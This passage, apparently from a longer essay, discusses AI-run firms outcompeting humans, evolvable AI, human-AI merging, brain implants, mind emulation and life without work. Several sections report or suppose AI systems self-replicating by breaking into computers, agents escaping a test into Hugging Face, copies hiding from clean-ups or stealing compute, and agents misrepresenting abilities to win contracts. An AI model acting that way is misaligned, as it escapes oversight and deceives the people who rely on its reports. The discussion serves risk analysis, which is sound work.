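Selection doesn't need much time if the winners grow quickly. Suppose AI-run firms produce 1% of an economy's output and grow by 30% a year, while human-run firms grow by 3%. The ratio of AI-run to human-run output after *t* years is

(1/99) × (1.30/1.03)ᵗ.

AI-run firms produce half of all output when this ratio reaches 1, and 99% of it when the ratio reaches 99.

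| Growth of AI-run firms | Growth of human-run firms | AI-run share after 10 years | Time to reach half | Time to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 3% a year | 9% | About 20 years | About 40 years |
| 8% a year | 3% a year | 1.6% | About 97 years | About 194 years |

Even in the fast case, human-run firms would produce 91% of output after a decade, and many people would see little reason to worry.

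As with relative disempowerment, a falling share of the economy need not make anyone poorer. Human-run firms more than triple their output in the 40 years it takes their share to fall to 1%. People may also own the AI-run firms, and a government could tax those firms or require them to have human directors. Human-run firms could adopt whatever made their rivals grow, until the two kinds of firm were hard to tell apart.

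The growth rates also would not stay constant. Growth of 30% a year for 40 years is a 36,000-fold increase, and AI-run firms might run short of energy, land or customers long before that. The slow case covers nearly two centuries, and nobody can forecast a gap in growth rates over such a period. The calculation also assumes that firms pass on the traits that made them grow to their new branches and imitators. Their growth counts as natural selection only if they do.

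### What competition could remove

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered where such a process might end in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He rejected the assumption that evolution tends to produce beings worth caring about, and described two futures in which it does the opposite. Both involve software minds that can copy themselves.

In one future, these minds hand over one mental function after another to specialised programs that perform it better. The most productive combination of programs may contain nothing that resembles a person, and perhaps nothing conscious, so the economy would keep growing with nobody to enjoy it. In the other future, conscious minds survive, but those that work all the time can afford more copies of themselves than those that stop for music, jokes or friends. After enough copying, almost all minds do nothing but work.

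Bostrom calls minds that value things like humour, art and play eudaemonic, from a Greek word for flourishing. He suggests that these activities may have survived in humans partly because they advertise a person's qualities to mates and allies. If future minds had more efficient ways to prove their abilities, that advantage would disappear.

Bostrom concludes that if eudaemonic minds are less competitive, only coordination could preserve them. People could try to stop purely competitive minds from arising, or they could change the incentives, for example by taxing those minds and subsidising the activities that people value. Because either policy would need to apply everywhere, he thinks it would require a "singleton", a single highest authority that can enforce its rules, such as a world government or a set of effectively enforced global norms.

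The growth calculation shows why he wants the rules to have no gaps. AI-run firms began with only 1% of the economy, so a treaty that covered the other 99% would leave out the very firms that needed controlling. But the exempt firms would need energy, materials and trade to keep growing, and the countries in the treaty could withhold these. A large alliance might therefore hold back competition for a long time without governing the whole world, if it acted while it still controlled most of the resources.

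### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may emerge soon.

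AI systems could evolve in a breeder scenario or an ecosystem scenario. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment, and whatever copies itself best becomes common. Experiments suggest that ecosystems produce trouble even when the organisms are very simple. In Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, followed by parasites that lived on parasites, although nobody had selected for them.

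AI might also evolve much faster than living things. Most animals have to wait for a useful mutation, but bacteria can pick up genes from different lineages, including genes for antibiotic resistance. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Rob Brooks draws an analogy with AI systems, which could work out what they need to survive, then find code that does it and add it to themselves. Developers already do something similar when they merge two models or attach an adapter, a small add-on that changes how a model behaves. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at work, but AI could also pass on what it has learned.

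An evolving AI would not need great intelligence to harm people, so the danger could come well before AGI. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. AI and people also use some of the same resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually take some that people need to survive.

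Attempts to control such a system could make it harder to control, much as antibiotics have produced resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet and one in a thousand can hide. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those that can hide. After one clean-up, about 5% of the surviving copies can hide, and after two, about 71%.

But the same two clean-ups cut the population from a million to about 350, so resistance doesn't mean control has failed. The outcome depends on how fast the survivors copy themselves. If the number that hide doubles between clean-ups, they will never die out.

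The three scientists also doubt that breeding would stay safe. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait made the animals harder to control. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control cows mainly because people have more of it.

Brooks finds their analysis sound but doubts that AI is a major evolutionary transition yet, such as the one that produced DNA. AI systems are growing larger and more complex, but organisms have often done the same without a major transition. He thinks a close enough union of people and machines would be one.

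### Domesticated or feral?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They argue that the more that intelligent agents direct the process towards their own goals, as breeders do, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness that blind competition produces. Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) applies the same distinction to the PNAS paper.

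On this view, an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. Breeders have seldom bred dogs that attack people. House cats, which roam freely, are only partly domesticated, according to an article on Human Progress. Developers, customers and regulators now select AI for obedience and helpfulness, sometimes to the point of making it timid and flattering.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as a step towards an ecosystem. In a letter published in PNAS in July 2026, Boudry replied that the process is still selective breeding, because the agents succeed or fail on coding tests that people chose.

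They also pointed to open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and pass on. Boudry answers that these models still have breeders, even if there are many of them. Medieval farmers developed crops without a central plan, and dog owners have bred dogs in many directions. If many people select AI for many purposes, he thinks AI is less likely to become selfish in the same way everywhere.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI has gone wild, but it doesn't show that the results will be benign. Boudry accepts that some people will breed AI to be addictive or to attack computers, and he compares them to the tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. The harm would then come from human greed or malice rather than blind evolution, but it could still be severe.

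Boudry also denies that intelligence brings a desire for power. Chess programs became far better than any grandmaster, he says, without becoming harder to control. But skill at chess would not help a program escape from a computer. An agent that can write software and persuade people has skills that would help it escape, whether or not it tends to use them that way.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders of complex AI can judge only its behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Arithmetic supports the second point. A system that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion actions would produce about 300,000 failures. Anthropic's busiest internal platform screened more than a billion actions in August 2026.

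In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. But a misjudged dog endangered only the people near it, whereas a company may run a misjudged model in a million places at once.

Müller and his co-authors also disagree with Boudry about deception. They think it gives AI leverage over people, which the AI might use to gain the ability to reproduce. Boudry says a chatbot has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. *Instrumental succession* similarly argues that people who expect AI to behave like a living organism forget that engineers built it.

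Boudry's claim is too strong if companies train chatbots on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that such ratings can favour conversations that leave people believing something false, so misleading answers could spread even if the chatbot has no motive.

### If AI did go feral

Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's argument, that highly intelligent AI could gravely endanger society if it reproduced without human supervision. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents and expects that some will get loose eventually, by accident or because someone wants them to.

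He doesn't expect this to be the end of the world. Computer viruses have fought antivirus software for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because humans bred their ancestors. Feral AI might likewise be fairly docile at first, though further selection could change that.

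Parasites need living hosts, so those that kill too quickly often spread less. AI that competed with people for electricity and land would have no such reason to spare them, which makes the comparison with parasites less reassuring. Competitors can drive each other extinct, and Boudry concedes that early humans wiped out several species of large animals. He replies that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI as well as with people. That hope is reasonable while companies that answer to human authorities own most of the world's AI chips, because their systems would have far more computing power than any escaped ones.

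### Who controls the copying?

The two sides agree about what would be dangerous and disagree about how close it is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a way to find out. They would check each AI system for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in the copies.
- It has some means of producing variation, such as rewriting its own code.
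- Rewards, sales or survival favour some variants over others.
- It can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented computers.

Rana and Singh ask whether a system can become a lineage, not how capable it is. Many agents already have some of these properties. The first matters most in this dispute, because the others are fairly safe as long as people decide which copies to make. Limits on copying are also among the remedies governments could adopt.

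Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and did so by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this behaviour but argue that the behaviour could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay similarly cites July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The reader thinks this shows that the line between domesticated and feral AI is collapsing.

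The attack is strong evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but weak evidence of evolution. Escaped agents become an evolving population only if they leave copies that differ in lasting ways and some of those copies leave more copies than others.

Each copy would also need computers to run on, and for now the cost of computing means that people control most copying. Computing costs roughly $2 per chip per hour, so a model that needed eight chips would cost about $140,000 a year to run. An escaped copy would have to steal that much computing without anyone noticing, or earn the money to pay for it. Smaller models would cost less and could spread more easily, but they would be less capable.

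### What do markets reward?

Even if people control which AI systems are copied, they might choose badly. Hendrycks expects market competition to produce selfish AI, while Boudry and Friederich think buyers will select AI that is useful to them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested this question on a small scale.

The researchers gave 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same difficult sum in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for submitting any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, they replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

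In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so agents had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token, or piece of a word, they wrote. In the first round they wrote 309 tokens on average and so lost about 209 units, a rate that would have bankrupted them within five rounds. By the last round, successful prompts included orders such as "Silence is mandatory", and agents were writing 160 tokens. Their accuracy had fallen to 10%, because the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right.

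The researchers also ran a version with no market, replacing agents at random. Accuracy there rose to 67%, though this may have been chance. The rewording may therefore explain part of the gain in the first market, but not the collapse in the second.

The agents could not have planned this, because nobody told them how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt. The market kept the prompts that were cheap to run. Pilgrim and colleagues had chosen a task in which cost and accuracy were closely linked, and real customers would soon leave a service that got nine out of ten sums wrong. But customers often can't check legal or medical advice. The researchers also cite an experiment in which agents that rewrote their own instructions while bidding for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts as a result.

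Markets therefore seem to reward whatever buyers can measure and pay for. This supports Boudry's argument when buyers can recognise good work, and Hendrycks's when they can't.

Human choice also protects people only while AI depends on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how AI affects how fast the human population grows, and how people's responses affect how fast AI reproduces. Selection can favour AI that helps people, even if helping slows its own reproduction at first, because systems built on the same technology may fail together and people may then restore the ones that helped them. But this advantage can disappear if people can't tell which systems helped them, if there are too many systems for people to support, or if AI can manage on its own, as Butler argued of machines that could build and maintain other machines.

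Buyers already pay more for an agent that can work for a week without help than for one that needs help every hour. But a company that pays for an agent's computing wants it to stop when the job is finished, so the market has so far not rewarded agents that keep themselves running. That would change if agents could earn money, rent their own computers and start new agents with the profits. They would then multiply for as long as they earned more than they cost, even if some of that money came from fraud.

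## Could people keep their place by merging with machines?

If machines can outcompete people, people could try joining them. Evolutionary biologists who discuss merging have in mind a new organism, made up of people and AI, that would reproduce and evolve as a unit. In Silicon Valley, merging usually means changing an individual, for example with a brain implant. In *The Merge*, Vance profiles the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and describes the Merge as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. A person can decide to have an implant, whereas a new organism could take many generations to form, perhaps without anyone choosing it.

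### How two microbes became one cell

The complex cells of animals, plants and fungi descend from a partnership between two microbes. Well over a billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, a different kind of single-celled microbe. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the cell's energy. Both microbes once reproduced on their own, but a mitochondrion now has descendants only if its cell does.

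An evolutionary transition in individuality occurs when separately reproducing units become parts of one new reproducing unit. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI could go through such a transition. Human-AI pairs, as units, would have to meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: pairs must differ, new pairs must resemble the ones they came from, and some pairs must leave more descendants than others.

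Partners that have only just met can't pass on their partnership, but Rainey thinks outside circumstances can do it for them at first. He describes an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that were identical except that one glowed green and the other red. Researchers put a mixture of the two in each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of the communities and started two new ones from each of the other 30. When they chose at random which communities to keep, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mix, both strains survived.

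The researchers' rule about which wells to copy was enough to make selection act on whole communities, without requiring the bacteria to cooperate. Rainey expects the strains would eventually evolve ways of keeping themselves in balance and no longer need the rule, but this prediction comes from mathematical models rather than the experiment.

### An AI inherited from one's parents

For people, the rule could be a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs to a new device for each child. The devices would not need to reproduce themselves. Children would inherit both their parents' genes and their AI, so if some combinations of person and AI raised more children than others, selection would act on the combination. Rainey notes that families already do a little of this when they hand down phones with the apps still on them. He also worries that governments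 or religious groups could tamper with the copying to bias people towards their own goals.

Rainey argues that people and AI could come to depend on each other much faster than people and hammers, because AI learns from a person and changes what that person does next. Parents also hand down hammers, which affect how people live, but a hammer hardly responds to its user.

He calls such a transition "imminently realizable". That may be true of the law, but its evolutionary effects would be very slow. Suppose 1% of people inherit a kind of AI that leads them to have 5% more children than others. It would take them about 94 generations, or more than 2,300 years, to become half the population. The inheritance would also have to last that long. A software update could break the line of descent by overwriting what the parents had passed on. Children could also break it by switching to another company's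 product, which they could do more easily than a cell can replace its mitochondria.

This kind of selection would also favour AI that led to larger families, but that would not guarantee that people stayed employed or in charge.

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg proposed a version without copying in a 2025 opinion article in PNAS. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the article's opening, which imagines an AI system that spreads through human institutions and advises people everywhere but does not replicate. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) summarizes the article and describes humans as providing reproduction and energy while AI acts as the information hub.

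Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, concedes that an AI system of this kind would not produce a full transition. It could change which people did well, but a human and an AI would not reproduce as a unit. He considers AI that passes from parent to child the clearest candidate for a transition. Evolvable AI, which would copy itself, might also form partnerships with people, though its interests could diverge from theirs.

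Rainey's most plausible scenario concerns companies, because it doesn't depend on new human generations. Companies compete, but they don't normally have offspring that resemble them. If an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, the company could copy it to a new site and hire new people there. A restaurant franchise already does something similar with its manual and menu. Competition would favour the companies that produced the most branches like themselves. Rainey expects them to keep employees who complied with the AI's routines, but those employees would be more like replaceable recruits than partners.

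### What the mitochondria lost

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes, and the nucleus now controls it. Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection would act on the whole organism, regardless of where its parts came from. Whichever part was better at coordinating the rest would tend to take control.

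Hochberg is less worried about this. He points out that many of the great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still produced more complex and stable forms of life. But the parts of a stable organism can lose more than they gain. Mitochondria have been a great evolutionary success and are found in nearly every complex cell, but they can't live outside one. People in that position would still be needed but would have lost much of their agency.

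Cells might not need mitochondria forever. In 2016 biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondria, although its ancestors did. It gets its energy in another way, and genes acquired from bacteria appear to have taken over the last essential job its mitochondria did. If people's role were to supply AI with energy and maintenance, robots and power stations could replace them just as completely.

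A new organism would not necessarily have a mind of its own. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) notes that many biological collectives evolve as units without thinking as one. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration between people and AI, starting with tools that people can put down without changing their habits. At the highest level, a person and an AI would share memories that each could revise and that affected everything the person did.

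Suppose a woman remembers a quarrel with her brother, and her AI has a record of it. Many systems could remind her what he said. At Shi's highest level, her memory would also correct the AI's record, the record would change her memory, and both would affect how she felt about inviting him for Christmas. Shi finds no evidence that any human and AI have reached this level. Below that level, the human part of the organism would remain a separate mind, with its own wishes and possibly little power to act on them.

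### What brain implants can do

A brain-computer interface records the activity of brain cells and translates it into commands for a computer. Neuralink's surgical robot sews fine threads of electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. As the user tries to move a hand or speak, software learns which patterns of activity match each attempt.

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. That July, Musk predicted about a thousand recipients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* gives the company's own count as 21 in late January 2026 and notes that no health authority has approved the device. The 26th recipient had surgery in May, according to Teslarati's *Police sergeant recounts his Neuralink journey with Elon Musk's brain chip*.

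Neuralink announced on 28 October that a patient with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, had produced 75 words a minute in the first week of using an implant that decodes attempted speech. The software got 5.8% of the words wrong. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) cautions that the result comes from one person's first week and that Neuralink has not published a full paper. Outsiders don't know whether 75 was the average speed or the best, or whether the patient was reading prepared sentences. A university team had already reached 78 words a minute in 2023.

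Academic researchers have better evidence that an implant can work in daily life. Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, uses one from the University of California, Davis, at home. It displays the words he attempts to say and speaks them in a digital copy of his old voice, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. 江流川 reports that he had used it for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, adds that he works full time. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a slower implant that lets people type by attempting finger movements. The faster of its two users reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong.

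These devices can transform the life of someone who can't move or speak, but people who can speak would gain little from using them to communicate, because ordinary speech already runs at about 160 words a minute.

### Ten bits a second

Musk has long argued that people need faster connections to computers to keep up with AI. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that on 30 October he promised that output through Neuralink's implant would far exceed the fastest speech or typing within a few years. Faster output would help only if people could think of things to send that quickly.

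The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister doubt that people could keep their place by merging with machines. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that human thought runs at about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because readers can guess much of English from context. Assuming five characters a word, the same conversion gives rough rates for speech and implants.

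| Means of communication | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant, best user (Brown University) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink speech implant, first week (江流川) | 75 | 6 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 |

Zheng and Meister find similar rates in tasks that aren't limited by how fast people can move their fingers or tongues. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One champion who solves cubes blindfolded first studies the cube for about five and a half seconds, which means taking in roughly 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

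Neuralink's latest record for moving a cursor is close to their prediction. ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, puts it at 11.32 bits a second, and Tesla Mag reports that people using an ordinary mouse average 8 to 10. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the score also depends on how the test works. *Clinical Study*, from the rival company Paradromics, claims that its implant can transmit over 200 bits a second, but that figure doesn't measure how fast anyone can decide what to send.

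Other neuroscientists object that 10 bits a second leaves out most of what the brain does, such as the constant small corrections that keep a runner upright. This is a fair criticism of the figure as a measure of the whole brain, but it offers less support for Musk's argument, because people could not contribute those corrections to a conversation with an AI system.

People can contribute something important at a low data rate, though. A jury's choice between guilty and not guilty carries at most one bit. A keyboard is already fast enough if people's main role is to set goals and make a few large decisions, and a faster connection won't make them think faster if they have to think through the work. An implant would help most when someone has a thought but struggles to express it. For example, a composer would save time if an implant could transmit a melody as they imagined it, but nobody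 has yet shown that one can do this for ordinary composing.

### When the brain is the slow part

A merged worker has to compete with the same AI working alone. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which is human judgement, and AI speeds up the other nine a thousandfold. The merged worker now finishes in an hour and 32 seconds. If AI can also supply the judgement at the same speed, it finishes the whole job in 36 seconds, about a hundred times faster. An implant that improves only the machine's part of the work can't close that gap, because a rival can buy the same AI and use it without a human.

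Merging keeps a person competitive only while the brain adds enough to justify the extra time and expense. Chess centaurs, teams of a human and a computer program, lost their advantage once human partners no longer improved the programs' play, and putting the program inside the player's head would not have helped. People could still earn money from customers who wanted a human performer, but those customers might well prefer one without an implant.

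### Emulated minds

If the brain's slowness is the problem, one solution would be to run a human mind on a computer, as the economist Robin Hanson explored in *The Age of Em* (2016). Technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, model how each type of brain cell behaves, and run the combined model on a fast computer. If it worked, the emulation, or "em", would remember the original person's childhood and be able to do her job.

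An employer could then copy the best lawyer in the country a million times. Hanson expects competition between copies to push their wages down close to the cost of running them. He expects most ems to descend from a few hundred very productive people, and a typical em to think about a thousand times faster than a human. Biological people could not earn a living competing with ems. They would live on investments in an economy that might double every month or so, and those with neither investments nor someone to support them could starve.

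Emulation would thus keep human minds employed while making biological workers economically obsolete. A biological lawyer who lost every client to a copied human would be no better off than one who lost them to AI.

Even the ems' jobs look doubtful now. Hanson expected emulation to arrive before AI that could do most human work, but AI has advanced much faster than emulation. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and emulating it would take more than a wiring diagram. An em would also have to reproduce much of what a brain does, while AI designed for a job can leave out whatever the job doesn't need. If AI could do the same work with a thousandth of the computing, employers wouldn't save money by hiring an em.

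### Last year's enhancement

People who do gain an advantage from enhancement may not keep it for long. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015) that if enhancements keep improving quickly, each group of enhanced people will soon have to compete with a better-enhanced one. He calls this an "enhanced rat race". He later applied the argument to gene editing, where parents would choose an enhancement that their child could not easily exchange for a newer one.

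If enhancements given at birth made each year's children 2% more productive than those born the year before, a 45-year-old would face 25-year-old rivals who were 49% more productive, apart from any difference in experience. Sparrow concludes that it could be rational to ban an enhancement if people would lose more by falling behind later groups than they would gain from the enhancement itself. The argument is strong for memory or speed at work, where people compete, but it doesn't apply to a better immune system, which is just as useful to its owner when younger people have an even better one.

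Brain implants are easier to upgrade than edited genes but harder to upgrade than a phone. Vance observes that Arbaugh's implant, as Neuralink's first, would by definition be the worst it ever made, and replacing one means another brain operation. But software can improve an implant already in place. Neuralink says new software has cut some users' recalibration time from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. Such upgrades would slow Sparrow's rat race, though an AI system outside the body can receive the same upgrades without being limited by a brain.

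Implants would also give their suppliers power over users. El Español reports that Neuralink has built a feature that lets users summon Grok, an AI system from another of Musk's companies, through the implant. This is convenient for someone who can't use their hands. But if people needed implants to keep a job, whoever controlled the software could affect what they heard, what they paid and whether they could work. Merging would keep people relevant only if they could refuse an update or change supplier, and if the implants were cheap and safe enough for billions of people.

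### Would the survivor be human?

Merged beings could easily have human ancestry, but that would be weak evidence that people had kept their place. If AI coordinated an organism that included human bodies, those bodies would descend from today's people, just as mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria. But mitochondria have lost nearly everything that let their ancestors live independently.

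Memory and character are a more demanding test. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memories and intentions that carry over, rather than having the same body. An em might pass this test on its first day. But a thousand copies of one woman couldn't all be her, and they would soon diverge. An em that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and by then it might share very little with the woman it came from. It is also unclear whether an em would be conscious. If it weren't, the woman would not have survived, even if it still talked and worked as she did.

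Gradual replacement makes it harder to tell whether a person survives merging with a machine. If surgeons replaced a man's brain cells one at a time with artificial ones that worked identically, no single operation would seem to end his life. That doesn't prove he would survive the whole series, since small changes can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time.

A paralysed man who uses an implant to talk to his family is plainly still human, because he keeps his own memories, relationships and aims. A person like him has the best claim to have survived a merger with machines, but he still thinks at the speed of a human brain, so he would be little better able to compete with machines than anyone else.

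## What would people live for if nobody needed their work?

If neither jobs nor implants kept people needed, they might still live comfortably, for instance on taxes or dividends from the machines, but they would have to find something to do with their lives. A bus driver who loses her job to a self-driving bus loses her wage. She also loses the benefits of having a job, such as a reason to get up, colleagues to talk to and an answer when strangers ask what she does. And she loses the knowledge that people got home because she drove them.

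These losses require different remedies. A government could replace the wage, and a club might replace the routine and the company, but neither would make passengers need a driver again. People who disagree about life without work are often thinking of different losses. The unemployed may be miserable because they are poor or lonely, while contented pensioners may still feel useful to their grandchildren.

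### Marienthal and after

The textile mill that employed most of Marienthal, a village near Vienna, shut down in 1929 and 1930. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda studied the village soon afterwards with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, when about three quarters of its 478 families had nobody in regular work. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging fees. Men walking down the main street stopped again and again, while women, who still had households to run, mostly kept going.

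Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, contact with others outside the family, a share in a common purpose, status and regular activity, all of which are hard to arrange alone. The Marienthal study can't show how much these mattered, because the villagers were also very poor. Families the researchers called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, while those they called apathetic had about 19.

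Later research has separated the loss of income from the other effects of unemployment. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser pooled more than 300 studies in 2009 and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of employed people. Studies that followed the same people over time suggested that losing a job was a cause of the distress. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann tracked working-age men in West Germany from 1984 to 1989 and found that unemployment lowered their life satisfaction by much more than the lost income could explain.

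Much of that extra harm seems to come from what unemployment means to people. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their days hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to have a job. Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were also out of work.

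If stigma causes most of the harm of unemployment, universal idleness might remove that stigma, and the misery of today's unemployed would then be a poor guide to a world without work. But people would not gain a daily routine or new friends merely because their neighbours had also lost theirs. The men of Marienthal had many unemployed neighbours and still spent their days aimlessly.

### People who can afford to stop

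Retirement lets people stop working without disgrace. In a 2021 study of 8,113 older Americans, Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans found that people's sense of purpose rose after they retired, mainly among poorer people and those leaving jobs they disliked. People often retire because they are ill or unhappy, so the researchers used pension eligibility ages to isolate the effect of retirement itself.

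This is strong evidence against the idea that paid work is the only source of purpose, but retired people may feel they have earned their rest, and they live among people who work. A grandmother who looks after a toddler is useful partly because the child's parents are at work.

Many ultra-Orthodox men in Israel study religious texts full time, living on their wives' wages and public money. The historian Yuval Noah Harari reports that they are more satisfied with life than any other group of Israelis. Their community respects them, which shows that a society can honour something other than employment. But these men believe that God requires their study, so they hardly think of themselves as unnecessary.

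Studies of lottery winners come closer to a controlled experiment. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, analysed 3,362 survey responses from Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared only players whose prizes differed by chance, such as a winner and four non-winners of the same age and sex who had held the same number of tickets.

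| Outcome | Effect of winning $100,000 (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 |
| Satisfaction with life overall | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 |

Each $100,000 won in a lottery raises overall satisfaction by about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so a $500,000 prize would add roughly a third of a point. The gain showed no sign of fading with time, and satisfaction with money seemed to account for most of it. The mental-health score was based partly on questions about feeling important, according to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, and wealth did not clearly raise or lower that score.

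These results provide little evidence about life without work, because the winners cut their working hours only modestly. Most winners who had jobs apparently chose to keep working much as before, although they could afford to work less. Some may have loved their jobs, and others may have stayed because their friends were at work all day.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has often said that people may need some form of basic income as AI replaces them in jobs. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, that belief drove a large American trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. For three years, 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The larger payment raised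 the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share with a job or looking for one was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their leisure time increased the most. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year, but by the second the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

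Vivalt and colleagues contrast this fading with the lottery winners' lasting gains, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. Over three years, recipients got about $34,000 more than the comparison group. At the rate found for the Swedish winners, that sum would raise life satisfaction by only about 0.013 standard deviations, an effect that could easily go undetected in a trial of 3,000 people. Poorer people should gain more from the same sum, but these recipients knew that the payments would stop.

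Vivalt and colleagues cite a companion paper which found that people who received the money in the trial came to value work more and to think worse of people who don't work. Giving people cash while others still have jobs doesn't seem to weaken the belief that adults should work.

### Does purpose require being needed?

Everyone in these studies lived in a society that ran on human work, so the studies don't show what happens when people learn that nothing depends on their efforts. *Myth* (2026), by RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, calls feeling needed a core human need, but also says the end of compulsory work could be liberating.

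People can devote themselves to a goal even when nobody needs the result. Marathon runners train for months to cover a distance that a bus covers in under an hour, and amateur musicians rehearse pieces that anyone can hear played better on a recording.

But such activities create needs of their own. Nobody needs a Sunday football match, yet once 21 players have turned up, they need a second goalkeeper, and she knows the game will be worse without her. That need could survive any advance in robotics as long as the other players wanted a person in goal. Most amateurs also have jobs or families, though, so their enjoyment doesn't show that a hobby could sustain a whole life.

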